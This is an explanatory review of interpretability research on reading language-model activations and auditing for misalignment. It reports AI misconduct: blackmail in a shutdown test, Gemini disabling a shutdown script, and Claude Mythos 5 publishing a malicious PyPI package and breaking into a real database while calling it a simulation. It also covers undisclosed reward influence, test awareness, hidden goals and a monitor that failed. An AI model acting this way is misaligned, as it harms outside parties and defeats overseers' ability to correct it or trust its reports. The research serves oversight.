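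In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space holds readable content from about layer 38 to layer 92. Readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from later layers mostly give the next token. The researchers also found the starting point without using the lens, by feeding the model blends of two country names. In early layers, the activation followed the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, it was close to one country or the other.

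The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions would explain. To find out what this small share does, Gurnee and colleagues split the activation patterns for whole concepts into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. They then swapped one concept for another using only one part at a time. They did this on two tasks, one in which the model had to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, and one in which it answered two-step questions.

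| What the researchers swapped | New item among top five answers (naming) | New answer ranked first (two-step questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Word directions alone | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part inside the J-space accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance of a typical concept in the naming task, and roughly 10% to 15% in the two-step questions. Its effect on naming is not very surprising, since the lens picks directions by their influence on the model's output. The effect on two-step questions is better evidence, because the intermediate concept never appears in the output.

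The model also does a good deal without the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks, so a researcher could not have told from the readout alone which task used it.

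Sometimes the information appeared in the lens only when a question required it. Sonnet 4.5 could break lines of text at the right width while no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions in the prompt. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, and performance on analogies, translation, summaries and sonnets fell well below that of an unaltered Haiku 4.5. Performance barely declined on sentiment classification, judging grammar and finding an answer in a given text. On maths problems, it declined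 much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the model had less to keep track of internally.

When the J-space was removed, the model's performance held up on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but not on open trivia questions, though both depend on recalling facts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model needs the J-space when it must pass a result to whatever operation the context requires, but they say they can't predict whether a new task will need it.

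They compare the J-space to the global workspace, an idea from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, people become conscious of information when many brain processes can use it at once. They take no position on whether Claude experiences anything.

### What a list of words leaves out

The lens can show only concepts that have a single token. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". A prompt injection, a hidden attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads, appears as two separate words.

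This may explain some failed interventions. Gurnee and colleagues swapped one country, month, animal or number for another across 16 kinds of question, and the model ranked the correct new answer first in 76 of 192 trials. The swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none with numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its internal directions for them may not match the number tokens.

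The researchers also built a template lens covering about 12,700 common words of any length, using the model's average activation just before each word. It read "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" correctly but, like the tuned lens, sometimes jumped ahead to the answer.

A list also doesn't show how its items relate to one another. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a correct answer or a confused one. Some readouts make no sense, and Gurnee and colleagues have not worked out why.

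### Nanda's review

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, to publicly review the work. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), Nanda divides the work into four claims. Nanda accepts that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, and that the Jacobian lens reads this memory better than the logit lens. The review is less certain about the other two claims. Nanda is "somewhat persuaded" that the Jacobian lens is useful in practice, and has no strong opinion on the comparison with a global workspace.

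Nanda expects the lens to be best at suggesting hypotheses. A good example is a model trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide that it does so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens's output even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23, but never appeared for a version without the hidden goal. The logit lens showed neither word for the model with the goal. Nanda was impressed by the result but warned that training a model to have a secret may make the secret unusually easy to find. In real investigations, Nanda expects the lens to produce many false positives and miss important things, and would not be surprised if it didn't help in a given case.

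Nanda was more doubtful about an experiment in which Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for such words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. But the removal may have worked mainly by stopping the model from writing those words, since a model that hasn't written "this is a test" may act differently for that reason alone.

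With two junior researchers, Nanda also tried the lens on Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Nanda reports replicating the core claims, including the results on misspelled words and on prompts in other languages, but the attempts with poetry and arithmetic failed. On two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, contrary to what the spider example suggests. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy, the model too weak, or the experiments flawed. Still, the most convincing evidence about multi-step reasoning came from Claude models, whose weights outsiders can't examine.

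Qwen's vocabulary allowed one new observation because it has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". These tokens appeared when the model processed ambiguous sentences, and steering the model away from them made it less likely to detect puns. Nanda calls the finding preliminary. Claude may have similar states that the lens can't identify because no single token describes them.

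*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* is more negative. The Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested, and using 150 passages instead of 30 made little difference. Predicting the answer is a poor test, because Gurnee and colleagues found that their lens was the worst of the three lenses at it in Claude too. But the Jacobian lens also did worse in GPT-2 on a second test that should have favoured it. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and nobody knows how large a model must be to have a useful J-space.

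### Cleaner readings from early layers

Gurnee and colleagues could not tell whether early layers contain nothing that the model could put into words, or whether their lens fails there. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* provides evidence that the lens's failure is at least part of the explanation. To compute a Jacobian, software works backwards from the final layer, and errors build up along the way. The R-lens treats some parts of each layer, such as the factor that rescales the residual stream, as constants during this backward pass, without changing how the model itself runs.

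The R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 on the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", while the original lens showed it at layer 14. (These are layer numbers, not percentages.) At the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the original lens ranked it below 1,000th. The model may not use such associations in its reasoning, but in most of the models tested, removing R-lens directions from the first half of the layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions more than removing the original lens's directions. This is also some evidence that intermediate concepts matter in models other than Claude. The R-lens was no better than the original on the smallest models, and its advantage tended to grow with model size.

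The J++ lens is designed to reduce noise in the average Jacobian. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, note that some positions in a text produce very noisy Jacobians, and that the original lens gives them the same weight as any other. They group similar activations, compute a Jacobian for each group and combine these using learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. They also use the R-lens's backward pass and filter out words that keep appearing for no good reason. In their tests, the J++ lens found intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier version, though they describe the October 2026 results as preliminary.

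Like the original, each new lens uses a single linear map per layer and outputs a list of tokens. The new lenses produce cleaner lists, but they don't extend the vocabulary or show how the tokens relate to each other.

### The other nine-tenths

If the J-space holds at most 10% of the variance, reading every list at every layer would still leave at least 90% of it undescribed. But variance is a poor measure of importance, as the swapping experiments showed, and much of the rest looks dull. Gurnee and colleagues sorted the features of a sparse autoencoder and found that, excluding those that simply trigger the next word, no more than about 15% lined up with the J-space at any layer. Typical features outside the J-space marked the first digit of a page range in a citation, or a section heading in an academic paper.

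An auditor looking for a plan or a suspicion may not need the details that lie outside the J-space, but some of them clearly affect behaviour, including the line lengths that determine where Claude breaks a line. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could also bypass the J-space if training had made it automatic enough. So although a worrying word in the lens is a good reason to investigate, finding none is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

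The 10% figure applies to this lens, and a better one might capture more. Gurnee and colleagues also trained a version that produces short phrases and needs much more compute. It explained 31% of the variance in Haiku 4.5, but on a rescaled measure, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. The researchers don't offer the lens as a replacement for other methods. Natural language autoencoders, for instance, are meant to describe the whole activation in sentences, including anything outside the J-space.

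## The case for training a model to describe activations in words

Some researchers train a language model to take an activation as input and describe its contents in ordinary English, because a model can write whole sentences where a lens gives only a list of words. They start with a description anyone can read immediately and leave the mechanism behind it to other methods.

Of the five views, this one has the strongest claim to a general-purpose method. The same trained model should be able to describe any activation, whether it involves a rhyme, a user's nationality or a plan to cheat, without anyone deciding in advance what to look for. Researchers can also measure how much of an activation a description captures.

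### From labelling neurons to answering questions

In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2 from passages that activated them. GPT-4 then used each label alone to predict the neuron's activations, and the label's score measured how well the predictions matched the real values. More than 1,000 labels, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Like other labels of this kind, they didn't describe how a neuron affects the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron active on full stops, which might be preparing the model to write a capital letter or keeping count of the sentences.

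In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt proposed LatentQA, a method for asking questions about whole activations instead. Suppose a chatbot is instructed to talk like a pirate. The researchers save activations from the conversation and train a second copy of the model to answer questions about them, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" They know the right answer because it follows from the instruction.

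Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers of this kind on a broader mix of about a million examples. They kept the LatentQA questions and added yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. They also had the reader predict up to 20 tokens of the text just before or after the activations. To feed in an activation v, they put a placeholder in the reader's prompt and changed the reader's own activation h at that position, early in the network:

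h′ = h + ‖h‖ (v / ‖v‖)

The rescaling gives v the same length as h, so activations from different layers arrive at a consistent size.

The oracles were trained only on activations from ordinary models, but they also worked on versions trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B had each been trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On three of four such tasks, the oracles matched or beat every other method tested, including those that only prompt the model and read its replies.

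Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles also often answer even when their confidence is low. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* tested whether an oracle could tell if a model was about to answer A or B. The oracle scored 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A bigger limitation is that researchers have to know the answers to the training questions. They can look up the tone that an instruction asked for or the next few words of a passage, but not whether a model suspects it is being tested. They therefore can't write training examples about that, and have to hope that training on other questions carries over. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes better conversations and activations from several layers, but predicts that the largest gains will come from improving the part of the training that needs no labelled answers.

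A question can also suggest an answer to the model reading the activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%. Given a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up an unrelated reason about brand names being easy to remember.

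### How a natural language autoencoder works

The main method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, does without questions. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z. The reconstructor turns z into an activation ĥ without seeing the original. If ĥ is close to h, the text must have carried much of the information in h. (Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time.)

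1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking for a description of a vector, with h, suitably scaled, in place of one token's usual starting numbers. It writes four or five short passages, less than 500 tokens in all.
2. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its activation at the last token into ĥ.
3. Training minimises the loss L, the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² over many activations and descriptions.

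The fraction of variance explained compares this loss with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error were 0.15, the score would be 0.7.

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word. So the researchers first trained it on summaries, as a warm start. They cut passages of text at random points and saved the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then read each passage and listed what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the warm start introduces unknown biases, since the verbalizer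 first learned to describe a model's thoughts from another model's guesses about them.

In the second stage, the reconstructor still learns in the ordinary way, by predicting the known activation from the text. The verbalizer can't learn this way because the error doesn't pass back through a choice of words, so it is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, each receives a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖², and training makes the better ones more likely. The loss doesn't require readable English, so a penalty keeps the descriptions close to the style of the warm start. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers came to write garbled text while their scores rose.

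The final scores were between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The score grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each gain of the same size takes several times as much training as the one before.

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This led the researchers to malformed training data. It is hard to think of a question that would have revealed this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also give unprompted descriptions more weight as evidence, because an oracle asked about Russian might just guess yes.

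### Changing a rhyme by editing the description

The researchers tested the descriptions on the couplet about a carrot and "grab it", this time with Opus 4.6. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit several times. They edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They put both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other to get a difference Δ, and added it to the model's real activation at the line break:

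h′ = h + α ‖h‖ (Δ / ‖Δ‖)

Here α sets the strength of the change. Taking the difference cancels any error that the reconstructor makes on both versions. The edit worked about half the time, with the second line ending in "mouse" or "house". Some of the other lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change might only have made the model more likely to write that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but a line of code in the developer's instructions rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference. Odd answers became more common, and a random change had less effect. However, the model's behaviour depended on small details of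 the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it on the public version of the model.

Šekrst and Geld also question what the reward experiment proves in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). The experiment shows that the activation affects the choice of number, but the activation could represent the instructions, or a tendency towards some output, rather than a belief about what earns a reward. The edit would have the same effect in each case.

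The best support for a description comes from a separate method. In one case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph confirmed this, in which a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

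### What a good reconstruction can hide

Šekrst and Geld object that a text can identify an activation without explaining it. Their example is a description with two parts: the activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part. If so, replacing the second with a false story about the model's motives would barely change the score. An intervention could expose the false story, because the story would predict the wrong behaviour.

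A more extreme worry is that the two halves could develop a private code, so that the text carries information no human reader would find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes should break a code that depends on exact wording or order, but the scores fell only slightly, and the gap didn't widen during training. Cutting the text to two or three sentences lowered the scores much more, as expected, since it removes content.

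Private codes can arise in principle. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, built autoencoders for small models that processed template stories, where every fact was known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the descriptions contained false wording that the reconstruction depended on. With a reconstructor that had been trained separately, the share of false wording that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. A private code would produce this pattern. There is no sign of one in Claude's autoencoders so far, but a rising score could not rule it out.

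Dingeto also audited a public autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B, changing 1,517 specific claims one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably affected the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because the test missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activation. The overall score was still good, so it must have come mainly from the gist of the text.

This fits what Anthropic's researchers found when they had Haiku 4.5 pick out the claims that the Opus 4.6 autoencoder made about its input and check them against the text. False claims were common, and more often wrong in details than in themes. For instance, the description of a passage about Korean historical records got the subject right but named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that did not appear in the passage. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting true claims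 worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to be much use for checking a single claim.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but it should have fallen if the score rewarded truth. These were claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading it. People want this method for its claims about what the model is thinking, and nobody knows how often those are false.

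Training can reduce the errors directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used another model to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The verbalizer described a notice about a Korean language programme as "academic event or presentation announcement". Using the reward only briefly at the end of training made the claims substantially more accurate, with little loss elsewhere.

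### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than usual, which makes the test less informative. Developers usually notice this only if the model writes that it suspects a test. In one run of a blackmail test like the one Sonnet 4.5 took, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail anyone, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

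To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and described the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test or benchmark. Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers changed three things that should affect its beliefs.

- **Tests and real use.** They compared 16 evaluations with real conversations. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its own writing. Among 50 real coding sessions, the measure flagged two, or 4%, which the researchers took as an approximate noise floor. Both were conversations about designing evaluations.
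- **Steering.** They made a direction from the difference between activations on a prompt announcing a test and on a matched prompt without the announcement. Adding it raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- **Realism.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

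This is decent evidence that the descriptions track something that differs between tests and real use. Šekrst and Geld point out that this difference need not be a belief about being tested, since an activation that represented only an artificial-sounding prompt or a benchmark's format would respond to all three changes in the same way. Some of the descriptions counted as aware can be read this way, such as "Consistent with swebench task format". A model could represent that format without representing whether anyone was grading it.

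The percentages are also useful only for comparison. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post, reports 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and less than 1% for ordinary chats. The large gap is informative, but 26% is neither the model's estimate of the chance that it is in a test nor the share of problems on which it believes so. The figure depends on the rule that one flagged description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. Suppose each description independently had a 0.1% chance of being flagged. The measure would then flag 5% of transcripts if it used 50 tokens from each, and 18% if it used 200, with no change in the model.

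The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail test, it fell below the rate at which the model openly wrote about a test, apparently because 50 tokens from a response of several thousand often missed the relevant part. The noise floor is also uncertain. Two flagged sessions out of 50 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 14%, so an evaluation at 6% may not differ from ordinary use.

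### Whose knowledge ends up in the description

The verbalizer is a full language model with knowledge of its own, so a correct description may come from the verbalizer instead of the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested LatentQA for this problem, using questions such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. A verbalizer with access to Llama's activations was right 64% of the time, and so was Llama when it saw only the text. A good score on these questions therefore doesn't show that the verbalizer learned anything about the model beyond its input.

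They then taught models facts about invented people. The readers never gave a right answer when only the model under study had learned the facts. When only the reader had learned them, it answered 12% to 45% of questions correctly, depending on the topic, but a faithful reader would have scored zero because the activations came from a model that hadn't learned the facts.

Later readers do better on tests like the first one. Karvonen and colleagues taught models made-up combinations of ordinary facts, such as a fictional person's favourite food. Their oracles recovered about 14% of these from open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained reader, and 35% from Claude Haiku 3.5. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) has stronger evidence for autoencoders. It applied them to 12 models that had learned to hide a secret word, after training them only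 on the original versions of those models. The descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. The word was not in the text, and the verbalizer had no other way to identify it, so the information must have come from the activations. Planted secrets may be unusually easy to find, though, as Neel Nanda warned when discussing the Jacobian lens.

In Anthropic's most impressive auditing result, agents with an autoencoder uncovered a test model's hidden goal without access to its training data. This result is harder to interpret in this respect because the autoencoder started as a copy of the test model, so its weights already contained some information about the goal.

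Even when the information does come from the activation, the verbalizer may draw conclusions that the model never drew. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess when a piece of prose was written, how old a blogger was, or what a student's native language was. Under nearly all of 32 phrasings, Qwen guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Qwen may have recognised the answers but been unable to report them, or its activations may have held only clues that the verbalizer put together. An auditor who wants to know what a model believes would need to tell these cases apart.

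For some questions, no activation reader has helped yet. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) also had AI agents predict how changing a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. A single activation may hold little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

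### One layer at a time

Each of Anthropic's autoencoders reads only one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the choice of layer can determine what it finds. For the test model with the hidden goal, an autoencoder just before the middle layer produced descriptions about biases in the system that scored the model's answers. Descriptions from an autoencoder at the two-thirds point included individual biases, but not their source. The layer also mattered for the rhyme. Replacing the whole activation at the line break with its edited reconstruction had no effect in Opus 4.6, but in Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse" when the researchers used the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

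Bazzani and Mossing found that for six secret words, an autoencoder trained on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B did better when they gave it an activation from an earlier layer. So they built a version that takes activations from 28 layers at once but still reconstructs only layer 24. It found these words more reliably and did about as well or better on other tests.

A better reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a more useful description, either. In the same experiments, every test result improved during the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the descriptions became worse at showing how the model might have solved a maths problem and at revealing the period of a book, though the reconstructions kept improving. The verbalizer has limited space, and Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace details an auditor would want with others that raise the score more.

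Some information may never be put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention hidden triggers that researchers have planted in models. Other methods can detect these triggers, but the model may be unable to describe them.

### What it costs to run

Reinforcement learning raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71 for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, and took 576 GPU-hours (16 high-end GPUs for a day and a half). Training an activation oracle for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B took 90 GPU-hours, though on somewhat newer hardware. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an autoencoder also works on lightly retrained versions of the model it was trained for, with little loss in the score, so developers may not need a new one for every version.

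Running the autoencoder is a bigger obstacle. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every position in a 10,000-token transcript means generating about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts, and those in real audits are often longer. Probes and sparse autoencoders need only a small calculation at each token, so they are far better suited to constant monitoring.

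One way to save money is to average the activations over a stretch of text and describe the average. Bazzani and Mossing tried this on cases where a tool was broken and Qwen made up the result without disclosing this. Averaging over a longer stretch made the descriptions more likely to reveal the invention, until the stretch extended beyond the invented passage. For the secret words, any averaging made the descriptions worse, because the word showed up mostly at the start of the model's reply. An auditor who doesn't know what a model is hiding therefore can't know how long a stretch to average.

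## The case for starting from a practical problem

An auditor who wants to know why a model did something harmful has little reason to care whether the answer comes from a sparse autoencoder, a lens or a careful reading of the transcript. Some researchers therefore start with a problem and look for whatever method solves it. They don't expect one method to be best for everything, and they think people can make a model safer while understanding only a little of it. During 2025 and 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic both moved much closer to this view.

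### Why DeepMind's team changed course

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain why DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team was disappointed with its own progress and that of other researchers. Sparse autoencoders and similar methods left errors that showed no sign of going away. Models often compensate for a part that researchers remove, which makes interventions hard to interpret. Models also increasingly work in many steps, calling tools and reacting to the results, which is much harder to trace than the prediction of a single token.

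Meanwhile, the models had become more interesting to study. Before 2025, researchers had hardly ever seen a model change its behaviour because it recognised a test. Then Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic partly fixed the problem with one pair of prompts. According to Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team told the model in one prompt that it was in a test and in the other that it was talking to a real user. They subtracted the difference between the two sets of activations, and misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. The method didn't require knowing how the model recognised tests, and directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better. The subtracted direction might also have contained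 something about misalignment itself, in which case subtracting it would have caused some of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and colleagues mention this possibility but doubt that it happened.

### Choosing a test task

Suppose a team wants to catch an AI that is scheming against its developers. Nanda and colleagues would have the team pick a stepping stone (they call it a North Star), such as identifying hidden goals in future models. The team then needs a proxy task, something it can try on today's models with a clear result. For example, it could train a model to have a hidden goal and see whether researchers who don't know the goal can find it. A proxy task is good enough if success would convince the team that it had moved closer to the North Star.

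A reconstruction score fails this test because nobody knows what a somewhat smaller error allows researchers to do. DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and learned little from such scores. But practical tasks soon showed that simpler methods often worked better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector that reacts only to phrases like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss a liar that avoids them. In one well-known search for a hidden goal, the researchers' dataset included some obviously suspicious training documents, so a good text search could help find the goal.

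This approach leaves room for curiosity, but only for a limited time, ideally about two weeks. After that, researchers should find a testable prediction that doesn't depend on interpretability's own concepts. For example, two researchers whom the team supervised compared a reasoning model with its base model. The two models differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to correct itself. This suggested that the base model could also correct itself but was bad at detecting when it should. So the researchers had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when to go back. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

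### The simplest method first

Nanda and colleagues advise researchers to try prompting, reading a model's written reasoning, probes and steering before anything more complicated. They had followed this advice themselves to investigate a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to resist being shut down. The model was solving maths problems in a computer terminal when it received a message that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

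The team read the model's reasoning and found that it seemed confused about which instruction took priority, since it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. They did all this without looking at the model's activations. The explanation may not hold for every model, because the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

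### Anthropic's change of priorities

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly aimed to break models down into understandable parts and describe how the parts interact, work that produced attribution graphs. Over the previous year, it had turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on catching misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

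One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's output may reveal less and less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Another reason is that models have done things that need explaining, including attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds milder cases, such as Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website. In the 2025 talk, Nanda said it was plausible that someone would at some point catch a model doing something alarming, and argued that a proper response would require researchers to show what had happened and why.

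The two teams work somewhat differently. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. The work on Sonnet 4.5, which is DeepMind's main example of practical research, didn't begin with a proxy task. Lindsey's team was curious about what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Nanda and colleagues accept this, but they attribute the team's success partly to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

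### Tracing an attack back to its cause

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The most serious involved Claude Mythos 5. Its task was to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a secret. According to the prompt, it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One machine leaked its login details, and the model used them to get into the live database of the machine's owner.

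Claude repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In its first report, in July, Anthropic took this largely at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, Anthropic thought it had been wrong to make such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

The investigators learned where to look from the model's written reasoning. The model wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it wrote that attacking the real PyPI would not be okay, and then decided it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. That conclusion could be an honest mistake or an excuse, and the text alone isn't enough to tell which.

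To test whether the model could have recognized that the system was real, the investigators gave separate copies of it the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. The original model had clearly concluded this after only 1% of its actions, and had treated the results as simulated after 72%. The comparison isn't quite even, because the copies were answering a direct question while the original model was writing freely, but the difference is very large.

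To see how the model's answers changed over time, the investigators stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after settling on the malicious package, the model acknowledged this about 88% of the time. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. The answers also depended on the question's wording. The model admitted possible harm 13% of the time in ordinary follow-ups and 27% when the question came as a private note.

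Editing the transcript and rerunning the model from that point gave better evidence about causes. Just before the model committed to its plan, the investigators added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead with the plan in about 45% of runs with or without these signs. Whether it described its surroundings as a simulation therefore seems to have made little difference to what it did. A line stating that the host was on the public internet did stop the model from uploading the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

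The investigators also inserted a reminder to deal only with the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder came last, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that this momentum also affected how the model interpreted new evidence.

The investigators used natural language autoencoders and the template lens to compare the model's statements with its activations. They found weak evidence that some statements were more confident than the model's internal state, or inconsistent with it. Anthropic trusts the model's written reasoning and follow-up answers more, because researchers have more experience with them. The tools that read activations therefore seem to have contributed least, even though Lindsey cites the investigation as an example of why interpretability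 is needed.

Anthropic examined the training records last. Biased reasoning appeared in some transcripts from reinforcement learning, but it didn't become more common as training went on, so the training tasks probably didn't reward it directly. Adding more alignment tasks reduced it. Anthropic found no single root cause. It identified momentum and a selective reading of the evidence, but not what had produced these habits.

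Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within the permitted systems. New monitors that read the model's reasoning would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

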